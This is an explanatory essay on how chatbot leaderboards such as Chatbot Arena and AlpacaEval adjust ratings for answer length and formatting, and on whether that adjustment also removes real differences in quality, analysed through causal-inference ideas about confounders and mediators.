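# Does adjusting for response length and formatting also remove real differences in quality?

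## How rankings are adjusted for length and formatting, and the objection

Many public chatbot rankings are based on pairwise preferences. Two models answer the same prompt, a person or a third model picks the better answer, and a regression turns thousands of these picks into one score per chatbot. Longer answers tend to win these comparisons, and so, to a smaller degree, do answers with headings, bold type and lists. Since 2024, several rankings have used the same regression to remove that advantage from the scores. The objection is that length and structure are partly signs of a thorough, well-organised answer, so the adjustment may also lower the scores of models whose answers really are better.

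Suppose that in one comparison, or battle, a user asks how to undo the last commit in Git, the program most programmers use to track versions of their code. The first model takes about 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) to recommend `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which removes the commit and keeps the changes. The second model takes about 360 tokens. It gives the same command, then adds separate sections for users who want to discard the changes and users who have already shared the commit with colleagues. If the commit has been shared, the first command causes trouble and `git revert` is the right one. Both answers are correct, but most users would probably pick the second, and those who had already shared the commit would have a very good reason to.

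But suppose the second model had used its 360 tokens, with the same number of headings, to explain what Git is, restate the question and add a closing summary. Some users would pick that answer too. A fair ranking should credit the model for the first long answer, which is more thorough (it supplies more of the correct and relevant content that the prompt calls for), and give it little or no credit for the padded one. Counting tokens and headings can't distinguish the two answers, because they have the same number of each.

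### From votes to ratings

The best-known source of human battles is Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a UC Berkeley research project and is now called Arena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one. Human votes are slow to collect, so developers who want a score during development often use an LLM judge, a language model that chooses the better answer. One such benchmark, AlpacaEval, compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. A judge, also built on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that it prefers the new model's answer, and the average probability is the model's win rate. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard-Auto, which works similarly but uses 500 difficult Arena prompts. Its judge writes its own solution before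 rating its preference on a five-point scale, and it judges each pair of answers twice, with their positions swapped.

Arena turns its battles into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chatbot a single number for its strength. If model A has strength $\beta_A$ and model B has strength $\beta_B$, then

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_A-\beta_B)}}$$

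or, equivalently, the logarithm of A's odds of winning is $\beta_A-\beta_B$. (Odds of 2 mean two wins for every loss.) Each battle is one row of data, with +1 in the column of the model on the left of the screen, −1 in the column of the model on the right and zeros everywhere else. The fit picks the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. At that best fit, the number of wins that the formula predicts for each model equals the number that the model actually won, which will matter in a moment.

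Arena used to call these scores Elo ratings, after the chess system, but the chess system updates ratings after every game, while Arena fits all the battles together. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024) explain in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* that this is because the fit over all battles converges on the true strengths, where they exist, and the running update does not.

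The published ratings keep the chess scale, on which a 400-point difference changes the odds of winning tenfold. A model's rating is its strength multiplied by 400/ln 10 (about 173.7), plus a constant that is the same for every model. A 100-point lead means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or a predicted win in 64% of battles.

### Style control

In August 2024 LMSYS, the Berkeley-based group that then ran the site, added length and formatting to this regression. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* describes the method, called style control, and how it changed the leaderboard. The first version uses four features that a program can count: the answer's length in tokens, and the number of headers, bold elements and lists it has in markdown, the simple markup that chatbots use for formatting.

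For every battle LMSYS computes, for each feature, the difference between the two answers as a share of their total. For length this is

$$\frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

Dividing by the combined length makes the measure proportional. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, and answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both pairs. In the Git battle the value is 320/400, or 0.8. LMSYS then normalises each feature to a common spread, so that each coefficient refers to a change of one standard deviation in its feature and readers can compare the coefficients.

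The four normalised differences, $z_1$ to $z_4$, go into the regression next to the model strengths:

$$\log \text{odds}(A \text{ beats } B) = \beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma_1 z_1+\gamma_2 z_2+\gamma_3 z_3+\gamma_4 z_4$$

The fit estimates the style coefficients $\gamma$ and the models' strengths together, from the same votes. The estimate of the length coefficient comes from variation in length that the identities of the two models don't explain. The coefficient rises if usually terse models win more often when they write at length and usually wordy models win less often when they are brief.

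LMSYS's estimates from August 2024 are below. The odds and rating points follow from the coefficients by the conversion above.

| Style feature | Coefficient, all four features fitted | Change in odds per standard deviation | Rating points per standard deviation | Coefficient with length left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | +28% | 43 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | +3% | 5 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | +2% | 4 | 0.044 |
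| Bold | 0.019 | +2% | 3 | 0.056 |

With a length coefficient of 0.249, being one standard deviation longer, relative to its opponent, multiplies an answer's odds of winning by $e^{0.249}\approx 1.28$. That is about 43 rating points ($0.249\times 173.7$), or 56 wins in 100 instead of 50 between two otherwise equal models. Length accounts for most of the style effect, and LMSYS describes the formatting effects as second-order.

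A model's adjusted score is its $\beta$ from this larger regression. Li and colleagues, who apply the same method to their LLM judge, use it to answer the question "What would the preference be if everyone has the same style?" Suppose, as an invented example, that a wordy model beats a terse one in 62% of their battles, and that its answer is always two standard deviations longer. In the raw ranking it leads by about 87 points. In the adjusted ranking the models tie, because two standard deviations of length add 0.498 to the log-odds of winning, which is enough to predict the 62% win rate with the two models' strengths set equal. The result is the same whether the extra tokens contained warnings that the user needed or an unnecessary summary.

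Arena has since made the adjusted ranking its default view, but its publications don't give the exact date. When the site relaunched as LMArena in May 2025, it listed style control as a feature but didn't call it the default. A switch at the relaunch wouldn't appear in Arena's log of method changes, which began only in July 2025, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*. The switch had certainly happened by 26 August 2025. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that on that day Arena made ordinary Bradley–Terry the default for its leaderboard of search-equipped models, because style had different effects there than in ordinary chat. This exception would make little sense unless style control was the default elsewhere. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an outside tracker, still labels the text leaderboard of 28 October 2026 "style control, default view". Scale AI's *SEAL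 Showdown Technical Report* (2025), written for a rival arena, also includes a style-control step in its method.

### The length-controlled win rate

AlpacaEval got its own correction a few months before Arena did. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, wanted to know what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They predict the judge's preference for model $m$ over baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ from three terms:

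$$P(m \text{ beats } b)=\text{logistic}\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}}+\underbrace{\phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\text{len}_m-\text{len}_b}{\text{sd}}\Big)}_{\text{length}}+\underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,d_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

The model term corresponds to the Bradley–Terry strengths. In the length term, sd is the standard deviation of the length differences, and tanh flattens out, so extra length has diminishing returns. The tanh value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds 1. The third term accounts for models being strong in different subjects. In it, $d_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline, and $\psi$ lets the effect of that difficulty vary by model. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulties once, across all models, and then hold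 them fixed.

The length-controlled win rate is the average preference that the fitted formula predicts across the 805 instructions when its length term is set to zero. Like a raw win rate, it lies between 0 and 100%, is 50% when the baseline is compared with itself, and changes from 30% to 70% when the two models are swapped. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose from a raw win rate of 15.8% to a length-controlled 30.2%. A fine-tuned Mistral model from the company Snorkel, whose answers were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, fell from 34.9% to 30.0%.

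The two methods are similar, but Arena fits a single length coefficient for all the models on a leaderboard, whereas AlpacaEval fits a separate one, $\phi_{m,b}$, for each model from that model's own answers. AlpacaEval's existing scores therefore don't change when a new model is added, while on Arena every new batch of votes can shift the shared coefficient and, with it, every model's adjusted rating. Separate coefficients can also account for a judge that rewards length in one model's answers but not in another's. Arena's retreat on the search leaderboard suggests that the reward for length does vary, at least between kinds of task.

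A drawback is that each length coefficient is estimated from only 805 judgments, all of one model. If a model's answers were longer than the baseline's by nearly the same amount every time, the length measure would hardly vary, and the data would not show whether the model's wins came from length or quality. Dubois and colleagues add a mild penalty on large length coefficients to attribute such differences to the model first. A model that padded every answer equally could therefore keep some of the benefit in its length-controlled score. On Arena, the length coefficient would still apply to that model, because it is shared across models and estimated from other models' answers too.

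### Why adjust, and what might be lost

The case for adjusting is that longer answers are easy to produce and win votes. Dubois and colleagues ran the same models under different instructions. Telling the baseline model to answer "with as much detail as possible" raised its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while telling it to be as concise as possible and still give all the necessary information lowered it to 22.9%. Claude 2.1 started slightly behind the open model Mixtral (15.7% against 18.3%) but passed Mixtral's ordinary score, at 24.4%, when told to go into detail. A ranking that one sentence in the prompt can change this much is a poor guide to which model is better, and it becomes a worse one once developers start training models to score well on it. According to Dubois and colleagues, AlpacaEval's designers at first did not adjust for length because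 human raters also preferred longer answers, but the leaderboard's later use showed how far developers could exploit this preference.

The adjustment removes most of this variation. The baseline's raw win rate ranges from 22.9% to 64.3%, but its length-controlled win rate ranges only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Li and colleagues found the same on Arena-Hard-Auto, where asking Llama 3.1 70B for more detail raised its raw score from 44.5 to 53.5 but lowered its style-controlled score from 41.7 to 39.8.

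These tests show that verbosity raises a model's score, but they don't quite show that the extra words were padding. An instruction to give as much detail as possible changes the content of the answers as well as their length, and some of that detail may have improved them. Even after length control, the instruction raised Claude 2.1's score from 25.3% to 30.3%.

The objection is that the adjustment may also remove credit for thoroughness. Covering the case of a colleague who has already pulled the shared commit takes more words, and sorting three cases so that a reader can find the right one calls for headings or a list. The regression includes a variable for length but none for thoroughness. If thorough answers win votes and also tend to be long, the length coefficient includes part of the effect of thoroughness, and the adjustment subtracts it from the scores of the models that wrote them.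 In LMSYS's own table, a similar shift occurs between lists and length. The coefficient for lists is 0.111 when length is left out of the regression but 0.031 when it is included, because answers with lists are also longer. The length coefficient may likewise include the effect of something the regression leaves out.

LMSYS concedes as much in its limitations, where it names a positive correlation between length and substantive quality as something the study cannot rule out. Its example is a worked explanation of a reasoning problem, which makes an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues likewise list as a limitation the assumption that one wants to compare the models as if their answers had the same length. (The two groups don't even agree on what length is. LMSYS calls it a confounder and Dubois and colleagues a mediator, and the difference bears on what an adjustment can legitimately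 remove.)

Dubois and colleagues tried to game their own metric by cutting GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that did much better than the baseline at about the same length. Most of the resulting answers were useless, and the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate without the penalty was 25.9%. The truncated answers lost because they left out nearly everything, but because they were also short, the regression attributed their losses to length and adjusted for them. With the penalty, the length-controlled win rate was 12.2%, still more than three times the raw one. Nobody would seriously submit such answers, and Dubois and colleagues report that the penalty has an imperceptible effect on ordinary models. But an answer that is short because it omits two of the three cases a user might be in has the same flaw to a lesser degree.

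In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from a new kind of battle, held in the middle of an ordinary chat, and found that voters there favoured the model on the left of the screen. It corrected for this as it had for style, by adding one more variable to the regression. An answer's position on the screen has nothing to do with its quality, so this correction doesn't risk removing real differences in quality. Adjusting for length does carry that risk, because the model determines how long its answer is, sometimes for good reasons.

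The objection has a limit, because style control deducts only what an answer of a given length gains on average across all the battles on the leaderboard. A model keeps whatever its long answers win beyond that. But detail that helps the reader still lowers a model's adjusted score if it wins fewer votes than extra length usually does. Something like this may have happened on Arena-Hard-Auto. Li and colleagues told three models to explain things in as much detail as possible, and all three rose in the raw scores and fell in the style-controlled ones (Gemini 1.5 Flash went from 78.6 to 80.0 raw and from 75.5 to 71.2 style-controlled). The added detail may have been mostly filler that deserved the lower score, or some of it may have been useful and the deduction too large. In the Git battle, the answer with the warning about shared commits and the answer with the needless summary get the same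 deduction, so the thorough one comes out ahead only by the extra votes that its content wins.

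## The causal assumptions under which the adjustment removes only bias

The points that style control deducts could be bias or quality, depending on why longer answers win votes. The votes alone can't show why, because several explanations predict the same votes.

The designers' own terms for length don't settle the question either. LMSYS calls length a "confounder" but adds that the word's definition "is to some extent up to our interpretation". Dubois and colleagues use both "confounder" and "mediator" in the same abstract.

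In causal inference, a confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome, which creates a misleading association between them. A mediator lies on the path from the cause to the outcome and carries part of the effect. In a chatbot ranking, the cause is which model writes the answer, and the outcome is the vote. An answer's length can't affect which model Arena picked to write it, so length is a mediator here, not a confounder. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2022) advise analysts to adjust for a confounder to remove the false association. They advise against adjusting for a mediator when the goal is to measure the whole effect of a cause, because the adjustment blocks part of that effect.

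### Four reasons why longer answers might win

Length may sway voters without making an answer better. For example, a voter might skim two answers, assume the longer one comes from a greater expert and vote for it. If long answers win only for this reason, the length coefficient measures the bias, and subtracting it leaves the differences in content, as the adjustment's designers intended.

Alternatively, voters may care only about thoroughness, and thorough answers happen to be long. Padding an answer would then win it no extra votes. The regression would still find a positive length coefficient, because long answers win more often, but the adjustment would remove only credit that answers earned for being thorough.

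How much credit disappears depends on how good a proxy length is. Cinelli and colleagues work out a case in which a cause acts only through a mediator, and the analyst adjusts for something that the mediator produces. Here the mediator is thoroughness, and its product is length. If all the relationships are linear and all the variables have the same spread, the share of the true effect that survives is

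$$\frac{1-p^2}{1-m^2p^2}$$

where $m$ is the effect of the model on thoroughness and $p$ is the effect of thoroughness on length. With invented values of $m=0.5$ and $p=0.7$, the adjusted comparison keeps 58% of the better model's real advantage. With $p=0.9$ it keeps only 24%. The more faithfully length tracks thoroughness, the more damage the adjustment does.

Length or structure can also be useful in itself. Someone typing commands into a terminal can follow numbered steps more easily than the same steps run together in a paragraph, and a beginner may need the same idea explained twice. In these cases the list or the extra words help the reader, and the adjustment removes the credit for that. This objection seems particularly strong for formatting, since an answer can gain a list without gaining any content. But the formatting coefficients are small once length is in the regression, so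 adjusting for formatting changes scores by fewer points.

A model probably affects votes partly through length and partly in other ways, such as getting the answer right. Dubois and colleagues hypothesise that the AlpacaEval judge's preferences combine a direct effect, which measures the quality of the response, with an indirect effect that runs through "spurious variables" such as length. The adjustment removes everything that runs through length, so it leaves quality intact only if all of that is spurious, which is disputed.

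Blocking a mediator can also widen the difference between two groups. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, simulate a study of education and breast cancer. In the simulation, education lowers the risk of cancer by discouraging smoking but raises it by other routes. Overall, women with more education have a risk 2 percentage points higher. Adjusting for smoking increases the difference to 13 points, because it blocks the only route by which education protects. Similarly, if a strong but terse model leads the raw ranking despite leaving out useful cases, adjusting for length can widen its lead by offsetting the votes it lost because of those omissions.

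### How much quality the deduction contains

Most likely, the reward for length is part bias and part thoroughness. Suppose the log-odds that model A's answer beats model B's are

$$a_A-a_B+\lambda\,\Delta L+\kappa\,\Delta T$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the difference in length between the two answers, in standard deviations, and $\Delta T$ is the difference in thoroughness. The effect of length itself is $\lambda$, which counts as bias in this example. The effect of thoroughness is $\kappa$, and $a$ stands for everything else that voters like about a model, such as its accuracy.

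Nobody measures thoroughness on the leaderboard, but it tends to go with length:

$$T=\tau_{\text{model}}+\delta L+\text{noise}$$

When a model writes an answer that is one standard deviation longer than usual, the answer is on average $\delta$ more thorough. The term $\tau$ is how thorough the model is at a given length. (The equation doesn't mean that length causes thoroughness. It only says how well one predicts the other.) Putting the second equation into the first gives

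$$(a_A+\kappa\tau_A)-(a_B+\kappa\tau_B)+(\lambda+\kappa\delta)\,\Delta L+\text{noise}$$

This has the same form as the style-control regression, so the fitted length coefficient is about $\lambda+\kappa\delta$ and a model's adjusted strength is about $a+\kappa\tau$. But the quality that voters value is $a$ plus $\kappa$ times the model's average thoroughness. This equals $a+\kappa\tau+\kappa\delta\bar{L}$, where $\bar{L}$ is the model's average length relative to its opponents. The adjustment wrongly deducts the last term, $\kappa\delta\bar{L}$, which is the overadjustment.

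With the invented values $\lambda=0.10$, $\kappa=0.30$ and $\delta=0.5$, the fitted coefficient is $0.10+0.30\times0.5=0.25$, almost exactly what LMSYS estimated from real votes. A model whose answers are one standard deviation longer than its opponents' then loses about 43 rating points in the adjustment, of which 17 are bias and 26 are quality. If $\lambda$ were 0.25 and thoroughness had nothing to do with length, the coefficient would be the same, but all 43 points would be bias. If $\lambda$ were zero and $\kappa\delta$ were 0.25, all 43 would be quality. LMSYS's coefficient is equally compatible with all three cases.

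(The result is approximate, because LMSYS's regression is logistic. Smit and colleagues point out that adding a variable can shift an odds ratio even when the variable is neither a confounder nor a mediator. With coefficients as small as these, the usual approximation puts the shift at only 1 or 2%.)

The deduction doesn't depend on whether a particular model's long answers are good. The table uses the values above to compare three invented models that are equally accurate. Two of them write answers one standard deviation longer than the terse model's, but only one of these two is more thorough on average.

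| Rating points, relative to the terse model | Terse | Long and thorough | Long and padded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earned by thoroughness | 0 | +26 | 0 |
| Gained from length bias | 0 | +17 | +17 |
| Raw rating | 0 | +43 | +17 |
| Deduction for length | 0 | −43 | −43 |
| Adjusted rating | 0 | 0 | −26 |

An unbiased ranking would match the top row. The raw ranking overrates both long models by 17 points, and the adjusted ranking underrates them by 26, so with these numbers adjusting makes the ratings less accurate. In general, the raw error is $\lambda$ for each standard deviation of length and the adjusted error is $\kappa\delta$, so the adjustment helps only if bias makes up more than half of the length coefficient. The adjustment also moves the padded model below the terse one. Some people may welcome this penalty for padding, but it applies to the thorough model too.

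The padded model loses 43 points, although length won it only 17, because the coefficient comes from battles in which a model writes much more or much less than it normally does. For example, a model's Git answer may be unusually long because the model noticed the problem with shared commits, and the answer may win for that reason.

The regression uses many battles to estimate how much an unusually long answer affects the vote. The adjustment then applies the same estimate to models that usually write long answers. But a model may write one long answer because the question has three cases, and write long answers in general because its developer trained it on votes that reward length. The regression doesn't test whether habitual length brings as much thoroughness as occasional length does.

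The same problem affects AlpacaEval, although it estimates a separate coefficient for each model. A model that writes longer answers only when it has more content to include will have a large coefficient, and if its answers are longer than the baseline's on average, its score will be reduced by a large amount. The truncated GPT-4 answers were an extreme case. Their $\delta$ was very large because the short answers were almost always the bad ones.

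The adjustment can also remove too little bias. If models ramble when they're unsure, a model's longest answers are often its worst, and $\delta$ is negative. With $\lambda=0.25$, $\kappa=0.30$ and $\delta=-0.5$, the fitted coefficient is only 0.10. A model one standard deviation longer than its opponents gains 43 points from length bias and loses only 17 to the adjustment, so 26 points of bias remain in its score. Voters in this example are more biased towards length than in the previous one, but the fitted coefficient is smaller. Models could easily be thorough on some prompts and ramble on others, and a single coefficient would reflect only the net effect.

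When the causal structure leaves the answer open, Cinelli and colleagues suggest a sensitivity analysis that tries a range of plausible strengths for the hidden variable. For a leaderboard this would be fairly simple, because an analyst could assume that some share of the length coefficient is bias and deduct only that share. A share of zero gives the raw ranking and a share of one gives the adjusted ranking. If one model is ahead of another in both, it will almost certainly be ahead for every share in between, so the dispute about overadjustment matters only for the pairs that style control reorders. But if models ramble when unsure, this range is too narrow, because the true bias is larger than the whole coefficient.

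### Holding length fixed when something else drives it

The effect that both adjustments are meant to isolate is a controlled direct effect, the effect of a cause on an outcome when a mediator is held at a fixed value. Cinelli and colleagues define it as

$$\text{CDE}=E[Y\mid do(x+1),do(z)]-E[Y\mid do(x),do(z)]$$

where $Y$ is the outcome, $x$ is the cause and $z$ is the value of the mediator. The notation $do(z)$ means that someone sets the mediator to $z$, which is different from picking out the cases where it happened to be $z$. For a leaderboard, the controlled direct effect is how much the vote would change if one model replaced another while somebody kept the length of the answer the same.

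Dubois and colleagues say that methods for estimating this effect inspired theirs. VanderWeele (2016) describes the standard method, in which analysts add the mediator to the regression and read the remaining coefficient on the cause as the direct effect. *Implementation and reporting of causal mediation analysis in 2015*, a review of epidemiological studies, gives two assumptions that this reading requires for the controlled direct effect. The analyst must have accounted for anything that influences both the cause and the outcome, and for anything that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Arena largely meets the first assumption, because the site itself assigns the models. The second is harder to meet, because the mediator, the length of a chatbot's answer, is not assigned at random. *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* warns that the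 assumption usually fails for this reason.

LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation of a reasoning problem. If such explanations make answers both longer and more often correct, they break the assumption, because the regression doesn't record which answers contain one. A hidden variable like this inflates the length coefficient and also makes it misleading to compare answers of equal length. Suppose a wordy model and a terse model both write 300 tokens. That is an ordinary length for the wordy model, but something must have made the terse model's answer longer than usual, quite possibly additional substance. At equal length, the terse model's answers therefore tend to be unusually good for that model, which makes it look better than it is.

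Cinelli and colleagues illustrate this problem with the birth-weight paradox from epidemiology. Babies born to smokers die more often than babies born to non-smokers, but among babies with a low birth weight the reverse is true. This happens even though smoking doesn't protect small babies. When a non-smoker's baby is small, something else must have caused the low weight, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, and that cause can be more dangerous than smoking.

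Strictly speaking, AlpacaEval's question is about a natural direct effect, which is even more demanding than a controlled direct effect. A controlled direct effect would use one fixed length for every answer. AlpacaEval instead gives each answer the length that the baseline model chose for the same prompt, which is the value the mediator would have had without the change in the cause. For natural effects, *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* lists a further condition, that the cause must not affect any variable that influences both the mediator and the outcome. Thoroughness violates this condition because the choice of model affects how thorough the answer is, and thoroughness affects both the answer's length and the vote.

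*Correlated Confounding Variables Are Not Easily Controlled for in Large Survey Research* (Press, 2025) gives reason to doubt that Arena could fix this by adding more variables. Using a US survey of 56,705 people, Press tested the deliberately implausible hypothesis that drinking alcohol directly leads people to misuse inhalants such as glue and nitrous oxide. After he adjusted for more than 20 variables, including income, education, marijuana use and smoking, drinking was still significantly associated with inhaling spray paint, amyl nitrite and nitrous oxide. Press suspects that the survey missed traits, such as thrill-seeking, that would lead people to do both. He also simulated surveys in which one hidden variable drives all the answers and no answer affects another. In these simulations, the false association falls only in inverse proportion to the number of variables in the regression,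 so halving the association requires doubling the number of variables.

Style variables are especially poor measures of thoroughness. In LMSYS's data, the length coefficient is 0.267 when length is the only style feature and 0.249 when the regression also includes headers, lists and bold type. The small change mostly shows that counting markdown elements adds little information beyond length. To the extent that headings and lists do reflect thoroughness, style control subtracts their effect too.

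A direct measure of thoroughness would help more, but an analyst could not simply add it to the regression and read off the new strengths. Thoroughness depends partly on the model, and those strengths would give the model no credit for it. The analyst would instead have to take $\lambda$ from the larger regression and subtract only $\lambda$ times length from the raw scores. Without such a measure, statistical methods can give at most a range. *Controlled direct and mediated effects* (VanderWeele, 2011), which Dubois and colleagues cite, derives bounds on the controlled direct effect when there are hidden variables of this kind. Neither leaderboard publishes such bounds.

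### One coefficient, one curve and enough overlap

Arena's regression also assumes that an extra standard deviation of length has the same effect on votes in every task. Voters in other arenas seem to reward length differently depending on the task, which is unsurprising, since an essay and a unit conversion call for different amounts of text. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the true bias is 0.35 on essays and 0.15 on factual questions, and that the pooled coefficient is the correct average, 0.25. The adjustment then leaves a model that is one standard deviation longer only on essays rated 17 points too high on those battles, and takes 17 points too many from a model that is longer only on factual questions.

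A related problem arises if some models make better use of extra length than others. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that when a cause and a mediator interact like this, the controlled direct effect varies with the value of the mediator. For example, one model might write the best 50-token answers and another the best 500-token answers, so which is better at equal length would depend on the length chosen. Arena's formula excludes this possibility by giving each model one strength that applies at every length.

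The adjustment also depends on the assumed shape of the relationship between length and votes. LMSYS and Dubois and colleagues chose different curves, which can lead to quite different deductions. LMSYS's formula gives a value of 0.33 before normalisation both for 200 tokens against 100 and for 2,000 against 1,000. Dubois and colleagues' formula for AlpacaEval depends on the absolute gap, so if the standard deviation of the gaps were 800 tokens, the first pair would have a value of 0.12 and the second 0.85. Both groups had sensible reasons, but at most one of these curves can describe how a given set of voters behaves. Neither can describe voters who like medium-length answers best, because under both curves, if length helps at all, more length always helps more.

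An error in the curve is most serious where two models rarely write answers of similar length. Dubois and colleagues ran into this problem when they tested a simpler correction, the length-balanced win rate, which averages the model's win rate on prompts where its answer was longer than the baseline's with its win rate on prompts where its answer was shorter. They point out that the estimate becomes unstable if either group is small, as one will be for a model that naturally writes much longer or shorter answers than the baseline. The length-balanced win rate is also easy to exploit. When they truncated GPT-4's bad answers, it was 40.8 points above the raw win rate, compared with 8.5 points for the length-controlled win rate. The few good answers that were not truncated could make up nearly all of the "longer" group and so count for half of the score.

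Regression avoids the instability by extrapolating. Falcon 7B Instruct, a small open model, wrote answers that were on average less than a quarter as long as the baseline's, so few of its comparisons can have been between answers of similar length. AlpacaEval still gives it a length-controlled win rate of 4.0%, up from a raw 2.1%. The higher figure is mostly the fitted curve's prediction for comparisons that rarely took place. The prediction may be fine, but the leaderboard doesn't show how many comparisons at similar lengths a score is based on.

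### What it means to make two answers the same length

Even with perfect data, "the same length" would be ambiguous. An editor could bring the 40-token and 360-token Git answers closer in length in at least four ways. The editor could pad the short answer, or condense the long one so that each case takes a single line. The originally longer answer would still have better content after either edit, so it should win. The editor could also add the two missing cases to the short answer or cut them from the long one, which would make the answers about equally good. A claim about what voters would prefer at equal length means little unless we know which of these edits it assumes.

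In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) try to stop reward models, which score answers during training, from favouring long answers. They treat an answer as the result of its content and its length, and argue that ordinary pairs of answers can't isolate the effect of length because content usually changes with it. So they edit length and content separately. To change length alone, they insert or delete filler, repeat or prune sentences, and paraphrase. To change content alone, they remove or substitute details while keeping the length roughly constant. They use a classifier to check whether the meaning has been preserved.

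Style control estimates the effect of length by comparing answers that already differ in length, without editing any of them. Those differences come from padding, cutting, condensing and added detail in unknown proportions. If most of the variation between a model's short and long answers comes from detail, the adjusted score corresponds to long answers with some of their detail removed. Leaderboard readers who see "controlled for length" probably assume that only filler has been removed.

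*Cross-direct effects in settings with two mediators* makes a similar objection about medicine. To find the controlled direct effect of smoking on lung cancer, a researcher would have to imagine fixing every patient's other illnesses at set levels, which nobody could do. With chatbots, a researcher can fix the length by asking every model for an answer of about 150 words, then collect votes on the results. The votes would then reflect how well each model used those words, including what it left out. Neither AlpacaEval nor Arena does this, although the prompts that Dubois and colleagues used to make models concise or verbose come close.

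### Total benefit or preference at equal length

If all these assumptions held, the adjusted ranking would be a sound estimate of what voters prefer at equal length. Whether that is the right thing to estimate is a separate question. Smit and colleagues stress that whether an adjustment counts as overadjustment depends on the effect being estimated. Adjusting for a mediator is always a mistake when estimating a total effect, but it can be correct when estimating a direct effect.

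Health researchers face the same choice when they compare immigrants with people born in the country. According to *Adjusting for outcome risk factors in immigrant datasets*, they shouldn't adjust for risk factors through which a person's origin affects their health if they want to know how the groups' health differs overall, which is often the goal. They should adjust only if they want to measure the part of the difference that those risk factors don't explain.

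Someone choosing a chatbot cares about the total benefit to the user, who reads each answer at the length the model wrote it. Covering the right amount is part of answering well. A model that identifies all three cases in the Git question and uses more words to cover them has shown a skill that the terse model didn't. A comparison at equal length can erase this skill, and it also gives no credit for brevity when a short answer is enough.

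The raw ranking estimates a model's total effect on votes, not its total benefit. Because Arena assigns the models, this estimate doesn't need most of the assumptions above. But votes are an imperfect measure of benefit, since a voter may be impressed by an answer without reading all of it, or may vote before finding out that the command doesn't work. Someone interested in total benefit would want the raw score minus $\lambda$ times length, which neither ranking provides.

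The case for comparing models at equal length starts from the fact that length is easy to change. Dubois and colleagues argue that people usually think of a benchmark as evaluating a model, not the model together with the prompt that sets its style. A company that builds a voice assistant, or pays for every token, will set the length itself, so it needs to know which model does best within that limit. A ranking that rewards length also gives developers a reason to train for it, so even a correction that removes some real quality today could make the leaderboard more informative later.

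LMSYS argues from an example in which Model A writes good code and factual answers but is terse, while Model B is weaker on substance but writes long, flowery, attractively formatted answers. LMSYS wants to separate substance from style. The adjustment helps in this example because the wordier model is the worse one. If Model B's answers had been long because they were more thorough, the same adjustment would have counted part of their substance as style.

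Total benefit seems the better target for a public leaderboard, whose readers mostly want to know which chatbot will help them. Equal length is better for developers with a fixed limit, provided that "equal length" means what a model can do within the limit and not what a regression predicts. Measuring total benefit requires an estimate of $\lambda$ alone, which has to come from comparisons in which somebody changes the length and keeps the content. LMSYS said in 2024 that it was looking forward to running randomised trials of length and markdown, which could provide that estimate.

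## How Chatbot Arena rankings changed under style control

In an August 2024 analysis, LMSYS asked why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high on Chatbot Arena, and why Anthropic's Claude models ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Style control lowered GPT-4o-mini's rank and raised those of the Claude models. LMSYS published the ranks of 20 models before and after it added all four style features to the regression, both for all prompts and for a "hard prompts" category of more demanding requests. The table shows eleven of these models.

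| Model | All prompts, raw | All prompts, adjusted | Hard prompts, raw | Hard prompts, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| chatgpt-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Grok-2 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 | 14 | 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 | 4 | 11 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 16 | 11 | 11 | 7 |
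| Mistral Large 2 | 16 | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Athene-70B | 16 | 17 | 11 | 7 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 | 5 | 13 |

Grok-2-mini, a small model from xAI, moved the most, falling twelve places. Claude 3 Opus climbed six places overall and seven on hard prompts, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet also rose into a tie for first. The leader, chatgpt-4o-latest (the version of GPT-4o then running in ChatGPT), stayed first in both rankings.

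Small moves in this table are hard to interpret because many of the ranks are ties. Arena set each model's rank at one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning those whose confidence intervals lay entirely above its own. Five models shared 6th place in the raw ranking. In the adjusted ranking for hard prompts, seven models share 7th place, including Claude 3 Opus, which climbed into the tie. The next model, GPT-4o-mini, is 11th, not 17th, because only ten models are clearly ahead of it. A model can also gain or lose a place or two when its interval shifts by a fraction of a point and stops overlapping a neighbour's.

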